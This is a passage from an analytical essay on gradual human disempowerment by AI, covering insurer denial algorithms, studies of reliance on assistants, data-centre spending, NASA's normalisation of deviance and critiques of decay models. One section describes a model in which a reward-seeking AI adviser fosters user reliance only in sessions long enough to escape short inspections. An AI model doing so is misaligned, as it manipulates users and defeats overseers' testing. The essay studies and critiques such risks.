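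The best-known dispute concerns UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. Families sued it in 2023, alleging that it had relied on an algorithm to cut short patients' nursing home stays against their doctors' advice. The company said the tool guides its staff but does not make coverage decisions. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 22.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. Automation grew over those years, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from automation and how much from a stricter policy.

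Most appeals against health insurers' denials succeed, but few patients appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those, so they corrected fewer than one denial in ten. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the denials that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, that would be about 700,000 requests, more than twice as many as the insurers corrected.

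These totals cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they are evidence about appeals rather than about AI. Automation can let an insurer refuse a claim for almost no money, while an appeal still takes a sick person time and effort. AI could also write the patient's appeal, which would narrow that gap if the insurer had to respond seriously.

### How much AI decides now

Robodebt and the Dutch model did what officials had set them up to do. AI systems now have much more discretion, at least in the companies that build them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

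That is a remarkable change in half a year, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, and people supervised the work. Leading a piece of research also differs from deciding what the company should research, whom it should sell to or how much it should spend. The share cannot keep growing at the same pace, because it doubled almost five times in going from 1% to 26%, and two more doublings would take it past 100%.

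The figure also does not measure how much Anthropic depends on Claude. The company presumably still employs people who did that research in February, so for now they could probably take the work back over.

Reliance on AI can also grow without anyone deciding to hand work over. Sharma and colleagues mention that some members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches. An MP who does this keeps all her formal power, and parliamentary voting records would not show the change.

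### Reliance in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, is the largest attempt so far to measure this sort of reliance. It used conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential harm. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because if a person rated a conversation moderate, a model rating of mild or severe would still count as a match.

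For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate of severe potential for false beliefs would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. The study also found signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and in 0.018% for actions people seemed to regret. Both rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking advice may never go back and say so.

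The rising share of potentially harmful conversations was measured in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share rose most sharply around June 2025, about when new models came out. People asked about personal matters more often, but the share also rose among conversations on those subjects, so the change of subject cannot fully explain the rise. As assistants made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about them, which would make other problems look more common.

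Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a common method of training assistants would reward such behaviour. The method uses a preference model, an AI system that predicts which answers people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 conversations that invited harmful replies, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of harmful answers. The result is less worrying than the thumbs-up ratings, which favoured such conversations, but it suggests that this kind of training alone will not remove the problem.

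The study measures less than an institution would need to watch. It does not count a lost skill as disempowerment if the person can still see the world accurately and act on her values. By this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing important. The definition seems right for a driver, but not for a grid company that can no longer check its software.

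Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical account of how reliance might build up. The model tracks the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser, and updates it after each round of advice:

new reliance = (1 − d) × old reliance + h × (1 − old reliance)

Here d is how quickly reliance fades, and h is how strongly the adviser's messages encourage it. With d at 0.05 and h at 0.1, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 54% of the time after ten rounds, and the share eventually settles at about 67%.

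Suppose the adviser gets a reward whenever the person approves of its answer. It can give the best answer now, or encourage reliance and collect more approval later. Encouraging reliance brings more approval overall only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's simplest example, the best strategy is to answer honestly throughout a session of fifteen rounds, but to build reliance in a session of sixteen. An inspector who tested the adviser in short sessions would therefore find nothing wrong. Oberman shows that a fixed limit on the adviser's influence would cap part of the loss, and that erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to encourage reliance.

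The model contains no data, and it leaves out people who treat advice as information and make their own plans, as a good engineer would. But many institutions would find its two remedies hard to adopt. A grid operator, for example, buys planning software to follow its advice, and wants the software to remember last winter.

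## Whether AI data centres are built for users or for the system's own needs

People still plan the world's data centres, so if the present expansion already serves itself rather than users, the pressures that Hughes and Winner described were enough to cause this without AI planning.

Signs of those pressures are easy to find among AI companies, but nearly all of these signs also have the ordinary explanation that the companies expect customers to pay.

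### Three trillion dollars of commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg count. Some of the leases run for 30 years. Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more cash than their businesses brought in.

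The four largest builders spent just over $200 billion on equipment and buildings in 2024 (Fortune, *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, 2026). By July 2026, expected spending for the year was $745 billion (Morales, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

The $3 trillion is not all for AI. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, divides it into $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, which include Meta's consumer gadgets and the rights to films and other content for Alphabet and Amazon. Alphabet's commitments, at over $1 trillion, were nearly eight times their level a year earlier.

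Most of these promises do not count as debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley analysis that found about $3 trillion of them at seven companies in August, in addition to $770 billion in debts and leases on the companies' balance sheets. The US Federal Reserve reached a similar total in November, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two totals cover many of the same contracts, so adding them together would count those contracts twice.

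A developer with a signed lease from Google can use it to borrow money and start building before Google has paid anything. The lender and the developer then also need the project to go ahead. Hughes would have counted their interests as part of the system's momentum. But Axios notes that the companies could in theory renegotiate the contracts.

### The case for building bigger

Engineers have their own reasons for wanting so much equipment, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *AI's Scale* (2026). In 2012 three researchers won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which they ran on two graphics chips in a bedroom. Its error rate was 40% lower than the best conventional rival's. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades, and the networks' small size turned out to be the main thing holding them back. In Hughes's terms,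 computing power had been the reverse salient, the lagging part that holds back the rest of a system. Since the early 2010s, developers have increased the computation they use to train leading models four- to fivefold each year.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. On that estimate, each tenfold increase in resources improves the model by about the same amount. If spending $10 billion instead of $1 billion produces a certain improvement, a second improvement of the same size would cost another $90 billion.

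MacKenzie suggests that companies keep paying for such steps because they expect the company with the best model to take most of the market, and because some hope small improvements will suddenly produce a far more general intelligence. He quotes Altman describing OpenAI's early confidence in scale as a "like, religious, level of belief".

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the pursuit of scale was a choice. It pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model performed about as well as leading American models with much less computing power. But more efficient models do not necessarily lead to fewer data centres. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded to DeepSeek by predicting that more efficient AI would bring "exponentially more demand".

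Small improvements can also be worth paying for because errors add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and an AI system gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish about 36% of such tasks without an error. At 99.5%, it will finish about 78%. A customer might pay a great deal for that difference, even though accuracy on each step rises by only 1.5 percentage points. So diminishing returns on a test are poor evidence that companies are building data centres for their own sake.

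### Idle chips

Once a company has bought its chips, it faces the same arithmetic as Insull did with his generators. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and is useful for five years, or 43,800 hours. If customers use it half the time, each hour of use has to recover $1.37 of the purchase price. If they use it 90% of the time, that falls to 76 cents. If electricity costs 10 cents an hour, the owner gains by renting out idle hours at 50 cents, even though that rate would not recover the price of a new chip.

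A generator can last for decades, so its owner can wait for demand to catch up. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and an owner who leaves one idle for two years loses most of its best earning time. The pressure to find customers is therefore even stronger than it was in Chicago.

An AI company can also use spare chips to train or test its next model when public demand is low, such as at night. This is sensible, but it means that busy data centres are not proof that people outside the company want more computing. Some of the output goes into expanding the system itself, and this portion is called the self-investment share.

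The short life of chips should make it easier to stop, because a company that regrets its purchases can choose not to replace them. But a long lease makes stopping harder. A company with a 30-year lease that replaces its chips every five years will fill the building six times. In year 20 it will still owe rent, and putting in new chips may look cheaper to its managers than paying for an empty hall.

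Load factor therefore explains why companies look for users after they have built, but not why they decided to build. Winner's five patterns of reverse adaptation offer some possible reasons for that decision.

### Suppliers that pay their customers

AI companies use long contracts to depend less on the market, as Winner would have expected, and they also invest in one another. The Decoder described in February 2026 how big technology companies invest in AI developers such as OpenAI, which spend the money on cloud computing from the same companies. Those sales help to justify building more data centres.

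If a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on that company's cloud services, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales but has received no new money. In effect, it has traded the use of its machines for shares, which will be worth something only if other people eventually pay the developer.

*Ookla* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the major cloud companies have yet to fill. The chip maker Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to late October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Nvidia had also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, most of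 it for a single project in Ohio. The analyst James Kisner said a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of "just generating their own demand".

Nvidia's sales are too large for its share purchases to explain. It bought an average of about $19 billion in shares per quarter, and its revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion. Even if every dollar had come back as a chip order, other money would have paid for some $96 billion of sales, which is more than the total of $57 billion a year earlier. However, the calculation leaves out the guarantees, which can support purchases without Nvidia spending anything at first. Many of Nvidia's other customers are also cloud companies that depend on orders from OpenAI and Anthropic.

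Suppliers have financed customers for a long time, with mixed results. In 1905, General Electric set up EBASCO, the holding company that Hughes wrote about, to hold securities it had accepted from young power companies that could not pay cash for equipment. Those power companies found plenty of customers. Telephone equipment makers such as Lucent also lent to their customers in the late 1990s, and many of those customers went bankrupt. Suppliers that finance their customers expect demand, but they may be wrong.

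### Asking for favourable rules

AI companies and their investors have put large sums into elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were backing a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who oppose strict regulation of AI.

The federal government has also helped with construction. According to the AI Now Institute, in 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites for data centres, and President Trump, citing their need for power, signed an order to increase coal mining. The institute adds that governments can also provide demand by buying AI services for their own offices.

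Lobbying for profit would explain most of this, as it explains Standard Oil's fight against pollution laws. The industry also does not agree on what to ask for. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

If Winner is right, however, support for expansion should also survive changes of government, and so far it has. President Biden signed an order to speed up AI infrastructure in January 2025, a few days before leaving office, and Trump went further. This is only modest evidence for Winner, because the same companies lobbied both administrations, and both may have judged correctly that the country would benefit.

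### New work for old machines

Some of the newer companies that rent out AI chips, including CoreWeave and IREN, began as cryptocurrency miners, which run large numbers of computers to earn digital coins. They had equipment or cheap power, and staff with the skills to use it. When mining became less attractive, they could put these to a closely related use by renting computers to AI developers. BASF moved from ammonia to methanol in much the same way.

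Meta may do something similar on a larger scale. It built its data centres for advertising and its own AI products, but in October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it could eventually sell excess computing capacity to other companies, according to Storyboard18's *Big Tech's AI spending spree sparks investor jitters* (2025).

Technology companies are also looking for uses for the models themselves. In *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, Kneese and Woluchem (2025) describe companies refashioning their AI tools as key infrastructure for health care, defence, education and government.

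But a technology with many uses will attract companies to all of them. Someone who can build a system that reads contracts can probably build one that reads medical records, and hospitals may want it. CoreWeave's former miners also found customers who wanted what they were selling, which is how markets are supposed to redirect equipment. The pattern would be more worrying if a company kept filling its data centres with new projects after people had rejected each earlier one. Zuckerberg's remark does not show that Meta is doing this, because he was describing a fallback.

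### Promoting the habit

Insull used his Electric Shop to sell appliances, but AI companies can add their product to software that people already have. In January 2025 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to its consumer Office subscriptions and raised the price. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million customers. A cheaper plan without Copilot was still available, but the regulator said that customers learned of it only after they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

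A company that wants more revenue has an obvious reason to sell this way, whether or not it has idle chips. The case matters here mainly because it weakens a common measure of demand, the number of people who pay for a subscription that includes AI, which also counts people who wanted only a word processor.

Promotion can also make a product hard to avoid. In *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI to the car. Until the 1930s, many people in central Europe considered cars dangerous and a symbol of rich people's contempt. Politicians and industrialists then built motorways, introduced tax incentives and dismantled the alternatives until it was almost impossible to live without a car. Kayser-Bril, who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, expects AI to become just as unavoidable once it is built into phone operating systems.

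That would be the clearest case of reverse adaptation, but it is still a prediction. Drivers could not use a tram line that no longer existed, but a phone owner can ignore an assistant as long as banks, schools and public offices can still be reached another way. Whether people still have a choice would depend on those alternatives, not on how many phones have AI.

### A race and a shortage

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" and urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts of capacity a year. The phrase recalls the weapons "gaps" in Winner's account.

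The figures were accurate, but most of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce much less electricity over a year than their capacity suggests. Kneese and Woluchem add that the United States already had 1.6 times as much data-centre capacity as China in 2025. They object that US officials have used fear of China and an "energy emergency" to relax environmental review, while the United States still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and minerals.

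The simplest alternative explanation is that the competition is real. DeepSeek's success frightened American companies for good reason, and a government might reasonably want its country to lead in a technology with military uses. But DeepSeek narrowed the gap with less computing power, so its success was a better argument for making models more efficient than for building more power stations.

The electricity shortage can also be real. Where demand grows faster than power lines can be built, some customers have to wait for power. But companies that urge everyone to use more AI while warning of a power shortage are doing what Winner called double reverse adaptation. Outsiders then need to know how much of the expected shortage comes from actual use and how much from forecasts.

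### Signs of real demand

Companies selling AI services have grown very fast. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 63% in a year to more than $20 billion in early 2026, and its orders doubled to $460 billion, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Map $725 Billion AI Buildout* (2026). Kayser-Bril wrote in March 2026 that generative AI had yet to prove its commercial value, but that claim was already hard to reconcile with such growth.

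Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared the current spending to the company's first cloud data centres, which it spent years building before demand caught up. That business now earns more than $40 billion a quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. It shows that building ahead of demand can work, but it is a selective example, because the heads of companies that built early and found no customers seldom speak publicly about it. Amazon's original expansion also cost a fraction of the current one.

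Cloud revenue is better evidence of demand than capital spending, but it does not show who ultimately pays. A hospital that spends $1 million on AI because it saves $2 million in staff time is a different sort of customer from a developer spending its investors' money, but both look the same in the accounts of the company that sold the computing. Better evidence would come from separating sales to AI developers from other sales and counting what those developers earned from their own customers.

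The strongest version of the self-service argument, that nobody outside the industry wants the computing, is wrong. A weaker version, that companies are building more than users would pay for at full cost, may be right even if those users want a great deal of AI.

### Who pays for the electricity

People who never use AI can still pay for data centres through their electricity bills. Kneese and Woluchem report that electricity customers in West Virginia will pay more than $440 million for transmission lines that serve data centres in Virginia. In Louisiana, Meta has agreed to pay for new gas plants for 15 years, but the plants are meant to run for 30.

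If a utility borrows at 7% and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over 30 years, it still owes about 73% of the original sum after 15 years, because the early payments are mostly interest. If Meta left at that point and nobody replaced it, other customers would have to cover the remaining debt. Regulators could prevent this by making Meta pay more in the early years.

Omaar and Pasricha (2026) give the best reply in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours the technology industry. They argue that higher bills come from market design, and compare two regions where data centres are growing quickly. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic, pays power plants in advance to be available, based on forecast demand. ERCOT in Texas pays generators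 only for the electricity they deliver. They cite an estimate that PJM's higher payments would add $25 to $30 to an average household's monthly bill in 2025–26, compared with 2024, while Texans faced no similar increase.

This is persuasive evidence that rules matter, but data centres still share responsibility, because PJM's payments would have risen far less without the forecasts of their demand. The increase required both a badly designed rule and a surge in demand, and a government can choose which to address. Omaar and Pasricha acknowledge that Texas has its own disadvantage, since prices there can jump sharply when power is scarce.

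One detail in their account of PJM also supports the critics. Households can begin paying for a data centre while its site is still an empty lot, because the demand forecast alone raises the price. The forecasting tool at the invented power company had a similar effect, although the extra demand it predicted eventually arrived. Under PJM's rules, power plant owners can profit from forecast demand even if it never arrives.

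Omaar and Pasricha also point out that data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in the world's electricity use between 2024 and 2030. This is a useful correction to claims that AI dominates the world's power demand, but a global figure is little help in judging demand in Virginia, where many of the data centres are.

### The cost of memory

Phone and computer buyers compete more directly with AI companies for memory chips. The market research firm IDC found that supply agreements and firm AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and sales of phones costing less than $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

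In a shortage, goods normally go to whoever values them most, as measured by what they can pay. Someone in Lagos who cannot afford a phone may need it more than an AI developer needs the memory that would go into it, but the developer can offer more. The developer can also commit to payments years ahead, which a phone buyer cannot. Duvenaud's worry about families having to compete with machines for land rests on the same reasoning.

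Still, manufacturers can increase the supply of memory, unlike that of land. If prices stay high, they will build more factories, though that takes years. The shortage also hurts the AI companies. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to more expensive components, including storage chips, according to Particle.news. Part of the rise in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more machines, so the spending figures overstate the system's growth.

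### Forecasts that missed in both directions

People have been predicting that computers will overwhelm the grid since at least 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could use half of America's electricity within ten years. Its actual share was far lower. In a 2020 article in Science, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the work done by the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Better chips and better-managed buildings accounted for the difference.

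Those efficiency savings did not keep demand flat after 2018. According to the AI Now Institute, data centres' share of American electricity use has since doubled to about 4.6%.

Recent forecasts may be too high again, however useful AI proves to be, because developers often ask several utilities for power while they decide where to build. One 300-megawatt data centre with five applications can look like 1,500 megawatts of future demand. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest made the same mistake in the 1970s, when several of them each counted the same planned factory.

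Omaar and Pasricha use this argument to answer critics who say data centres are taking over the grid. Part of their evidence is indirect, because the Berkeley Lab study they cite tracks power plants waiting to connect, not data centres. Kneese and Woluchem cite a more direct test by the consultancy London Economics International. For American utilities' forecasts to 2030 to be right, it found, the United States would need about 90% of the world's supply of new AI chips, which is implausible because other countries are buying them too. An environmental group that opposes new gas plants commissioned this test, but it is simple enough for others to repeat.

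Both sides therefore have reason to distrust the forecasts. They draw opposite conclusions because the think tank sees the forecasts as exaggerating the threat to the grid, while Data & Society sees them as a justification for building plants that may not be needed. Kneese and Woluchem also suggest that building could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". That would require owners to fill the spare capacity with new uses, as the pricing tool does in the invented example, and owners of idle chips have a reason to try.

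### Towns that say no

Some communities have refused to host data centres. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply their drinking water. The same month, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre into the city. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects made up most of that total.

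Tucson also shows that a local refusal may not stop a project. The developer changed its cooling plans and continued on the same land outside the city. A company that needs power and land somewhere in a large country can keep looking until it finds a willing or desperate council, much as the national motorway network grew despite the revolts in San Francisco and Boston.

State and national limits are harder to avoid. Legislators in Virginia proposed pausing new projects until the state had dealt with existing requests for power. In Ireland, the grid operator has held back new connections because it fears they would make the network unstable. Omaar and Pasricha report that Amazon paused further investment there, which they treat as a warning about lost competitiveness. The Irish case is also evidence that a country can turn down data centres, and that it loses some investment when it does.

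Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill, which has not become law, aims to stop dangerous systems rather than save electricity, but it would remove one of the main reasons for building larger data centres.

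Opponents can therefore still use the kinds of explicit control that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. Residents go to meetings, councils vote and developers lose time and money. So far, opponents have influenced where data centres go much more than how many there will be.

### If the money ran short

A fall in investor funding would be the most informative test, because it would distinguish users who can pay from those whose bills investors were covering. There was a small preview in October 2026. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports that shares in the chip-rental companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in a week, and that investors demanded yields above 15% on CoreWeave's bonds. Nvidia's guarantees help such companies to borrow. *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?*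 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog) argues that other companies might have to postpone construction if Nvidia became less willing to give these guarantees.

AI data centre construction increasingly depends on borrowing. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Federal Reserve's November report, companies issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed also found that investment might soon outpace the telecommunications boom of the 1990s.

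The industry could shrink and still serve a real need if enough customers, without help from investors, paid enough to make its chips worth replacing. In the earlier example, a chip that is busy 90% of the time has to earn at least 86 cents an hour, including electricity, to meet that test. A drop in construction would not by itself prove that the data centres had been unnecessary, because companies cancel good projects along with bad ones when interest rates rise. After a crash, owners of idle chips would rent them out for little more than the cost of electricity, and people would find plenty to do with computing at 15 cents an hour, so heavy use then would not prove that the data centres had been needed.

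On Winner's theory, by contrast, the managers of a system that has acquired its own goals should respond to the loss of investors by looking for money that does not depend on users. Kayser-Bril expects governments to step in, because AI is useful for surveillance even if few consumers want to pay for it. IG Farben found a government customer in 1933. A government could take over the data centre leases to keep hospitals running, which is a reason its citizens could judge for themselves. Winner's case would be much stronger than it is now if the government instead acted mainly because the buildings already existed and lenders would otherwise lose money.

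## Institutional signs of drift and how to test for them

Testing each tool separately at the invented power company would have revealed nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think whole societies could likewise drift even if every AI system in them followed its instructions.

Testing single systems is also getting harder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary AI models from ones developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Even a perfect test of this kind would miss drift, since there may be nothing wrong with any of the systems. Detecting drift requires repeated inspections of the institution that uses them, because a single inspection can't show change over time.

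One of the best-documented cases of such movement comes from an organisation that made its decisions without AI.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The designers had not expected the gas to touch these rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened once gas reached them.

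On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches, but the shuttle returned safely. By early 1984, after more damage, the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring eroded by 0.095 inches still sealed, so NASA kept flying. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, leaving only the backup ring to hold the gas. The project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

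Mulloy's testimony helps explain how the limit moved. Before each flight, reviewers asked whether the latest damage was within "our experience base", and every safe return with worse damage enlarged that base. Suppose reviewers accept anything up to 10% worse than the worst damage so far. If ten flights in a row reach that limit, reviewers will have accepted 2.6 times the original damage.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation gradually come to treat as normal what outsiders would consider a clear departure from the standard. Her *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not alarm NASA's engineers. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. They attributed some unusually bad results to circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage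 became so common that the engineers saw it as the booster working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers could examine the seals only after a flight, so each safe return was an important part of their evidence.

*Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. She concluded that their actions had been consistent with NASA's rules. In a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says the commission mistook NASA's waivers, a formal procedure, for reckless disregard of requirements.

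The commission noted that NASA's rules required managers to report a launch constraint to the next level up, and the officials there apparently never heard of this one. But that lapse came in 1985, after the limit had been moving for years, mostly in meetings that followed procedure. An auditor who checked only whether staff obeyed the rules would have missed most of the change.

This case fits the definition of drift well. Nobody set out to fly with burning seals, and the astronauts could hardly have wanted to. The head of their office called the joint a seal "which no one that we know knew about". But this is a single case, famous because it ended badly, and engineers often have good reason to relax a limit as they learn more. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had grown used to years of foam striking the vehicle, makes it more likely that the cause lay in the organisation.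 An inspector can guard against drift by keeping the original limit on file and comparing each year's results with that limit instead of with the previous year's results.

### Measuring how much AI does

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure people's loss of influence. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge that measurement is hard because a society often has nothing outside it to be compared with.

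AI's share of GDP would be difficult to calculate even with perfect records. Suppose a translator and an AI system together produce 100 pages a day, while the translator alone would produce 20 and the AI alone 70. Output would fall by 80 pages without the AI and by 30 without the translator, which adds up to more than the 100 pages they produce together. Statisticians would have to choose a rule for dividing the credit, and the trend might depend on their choice. The share also doesn't show who benefits, since it rises both when a hospital uses AI to read scans and when automated companies trade only with one another.

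The fraction of decisions made by AI depends on what counts as a decision. If a retailer's AI sets 10,000 prices in a day and its directors decide to close a factory, AI has made more than 99.9% of that day's decisions. Pistillo and colleagues offer a better breakdown for AI companies by separating doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. They find that AI does most of the work and an increasing share of the review, while people still set the broad direction and approve the most consequential steps.

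Laws were complicated long before AI, and some of their length protects people in unusual circumstances. AI could also explain a law to someone who can't afford a lawyer. A more direct measure would be to ask a random sample of citizens and legislators what a law requires in particular cases, with and without AI help, and score their answers.

All three measures could rise in a country whose institutions served people well. They are most useful for choosing which institutions to examine.

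### The 8% and 9% rates

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how quickly disempowerment would happen. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention will push governments from one visible crisis to the next. Preventive work will then lose its staff, and officials will hand more decisions to AI because they can no longer make them well.

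The paper suggests watching five things: how much slower officials are than AI, how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs, how well agencies coordinate without AI, how often people challenge AI's recommendations, and whether policy moves towards goals that nobody endorsed. These are worth recording but easy to misread. If an official always takes ten days to make a decision and the AI's time falls from an hour to a minute, the ratio between their times grows sixtyfold, although the official is as capable as before.

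Sahoo also models an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 16% left after ten years. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years.

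The 8% and 9% are supposed to come from research on organisations and skills, but several of the sources don't match the claims they're cited for. Sahoo cites "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which is about remembering words for a matter of seconds, for the claim that people lose 10–20% of complex cognitive skills each month. Sahoo also cites "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity" for the ability that organisations lose when important staff leave. Kulveit and colleagues describe that article as an argument that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. Sahoo attributes a rate of about 8% a year to a 1989 book that supposedly tracked the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first modern privately run prison opened in 1992.

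The arithmetic is wrong too. Sahoo converts monthly losses of 5–20% into yearly losses of 8–12%, but losing 5% of a skill each month compounds to a 46% loss over a year, and losing 20% each month compounds to 93%. In a historical check, Sahoo also puts US federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and calls this about 86% of all federal spending, which was around $2.7 trillion.

Sahoo tries slower and faster rates, finds that the point of no return always arrives, after 8 to 50 years, and concludes the result is robust. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and any steady loss eventually uses it up. Suppose training restores 5 percentage points of the original capacity each year. With losses of 17%, capacity settles at about 29%. If staff keep practising, so that only the 8% loss from delegation remains, it settles at about 63%. So whether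 people keep enough capacity to regain control depends on rates for which the paper has no good evidence, and researchers would have to measure them in real institutions.

Six signs would be more informative than a general rate of decline. Each could also appear in an institution that is working well, so each needs a test to distinguish drift from normal operation.

### Goals that change to suit the measurements

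Suppose a water company aims to leave no household without water for more than four hours. Its software records complaints much more reliably than outages. Some years later, the company's official goal is to answer 95% of complaints within a minute. This is a small example of what Winner called reverse adaptation. An auditor could look for it by keeping dated copies of the company's targets and counting how often a new target replaced a result for customers with something the software already recorded.

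Changing a goal can be healthy. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to reset goals as part of being in control, and the old target may have been a poor one. The company could check whether a change did harm by continuing to measure the old result for several years after dropping the target. If households lose water no more often than before, the new target has probably done no harm. If they wait longer for water while the company reports success, the change has served the system rather than the households. A target that managers replaced just after missing it also deserves more suspicion than one they replaced beforehand.

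### Output that goes back into the system

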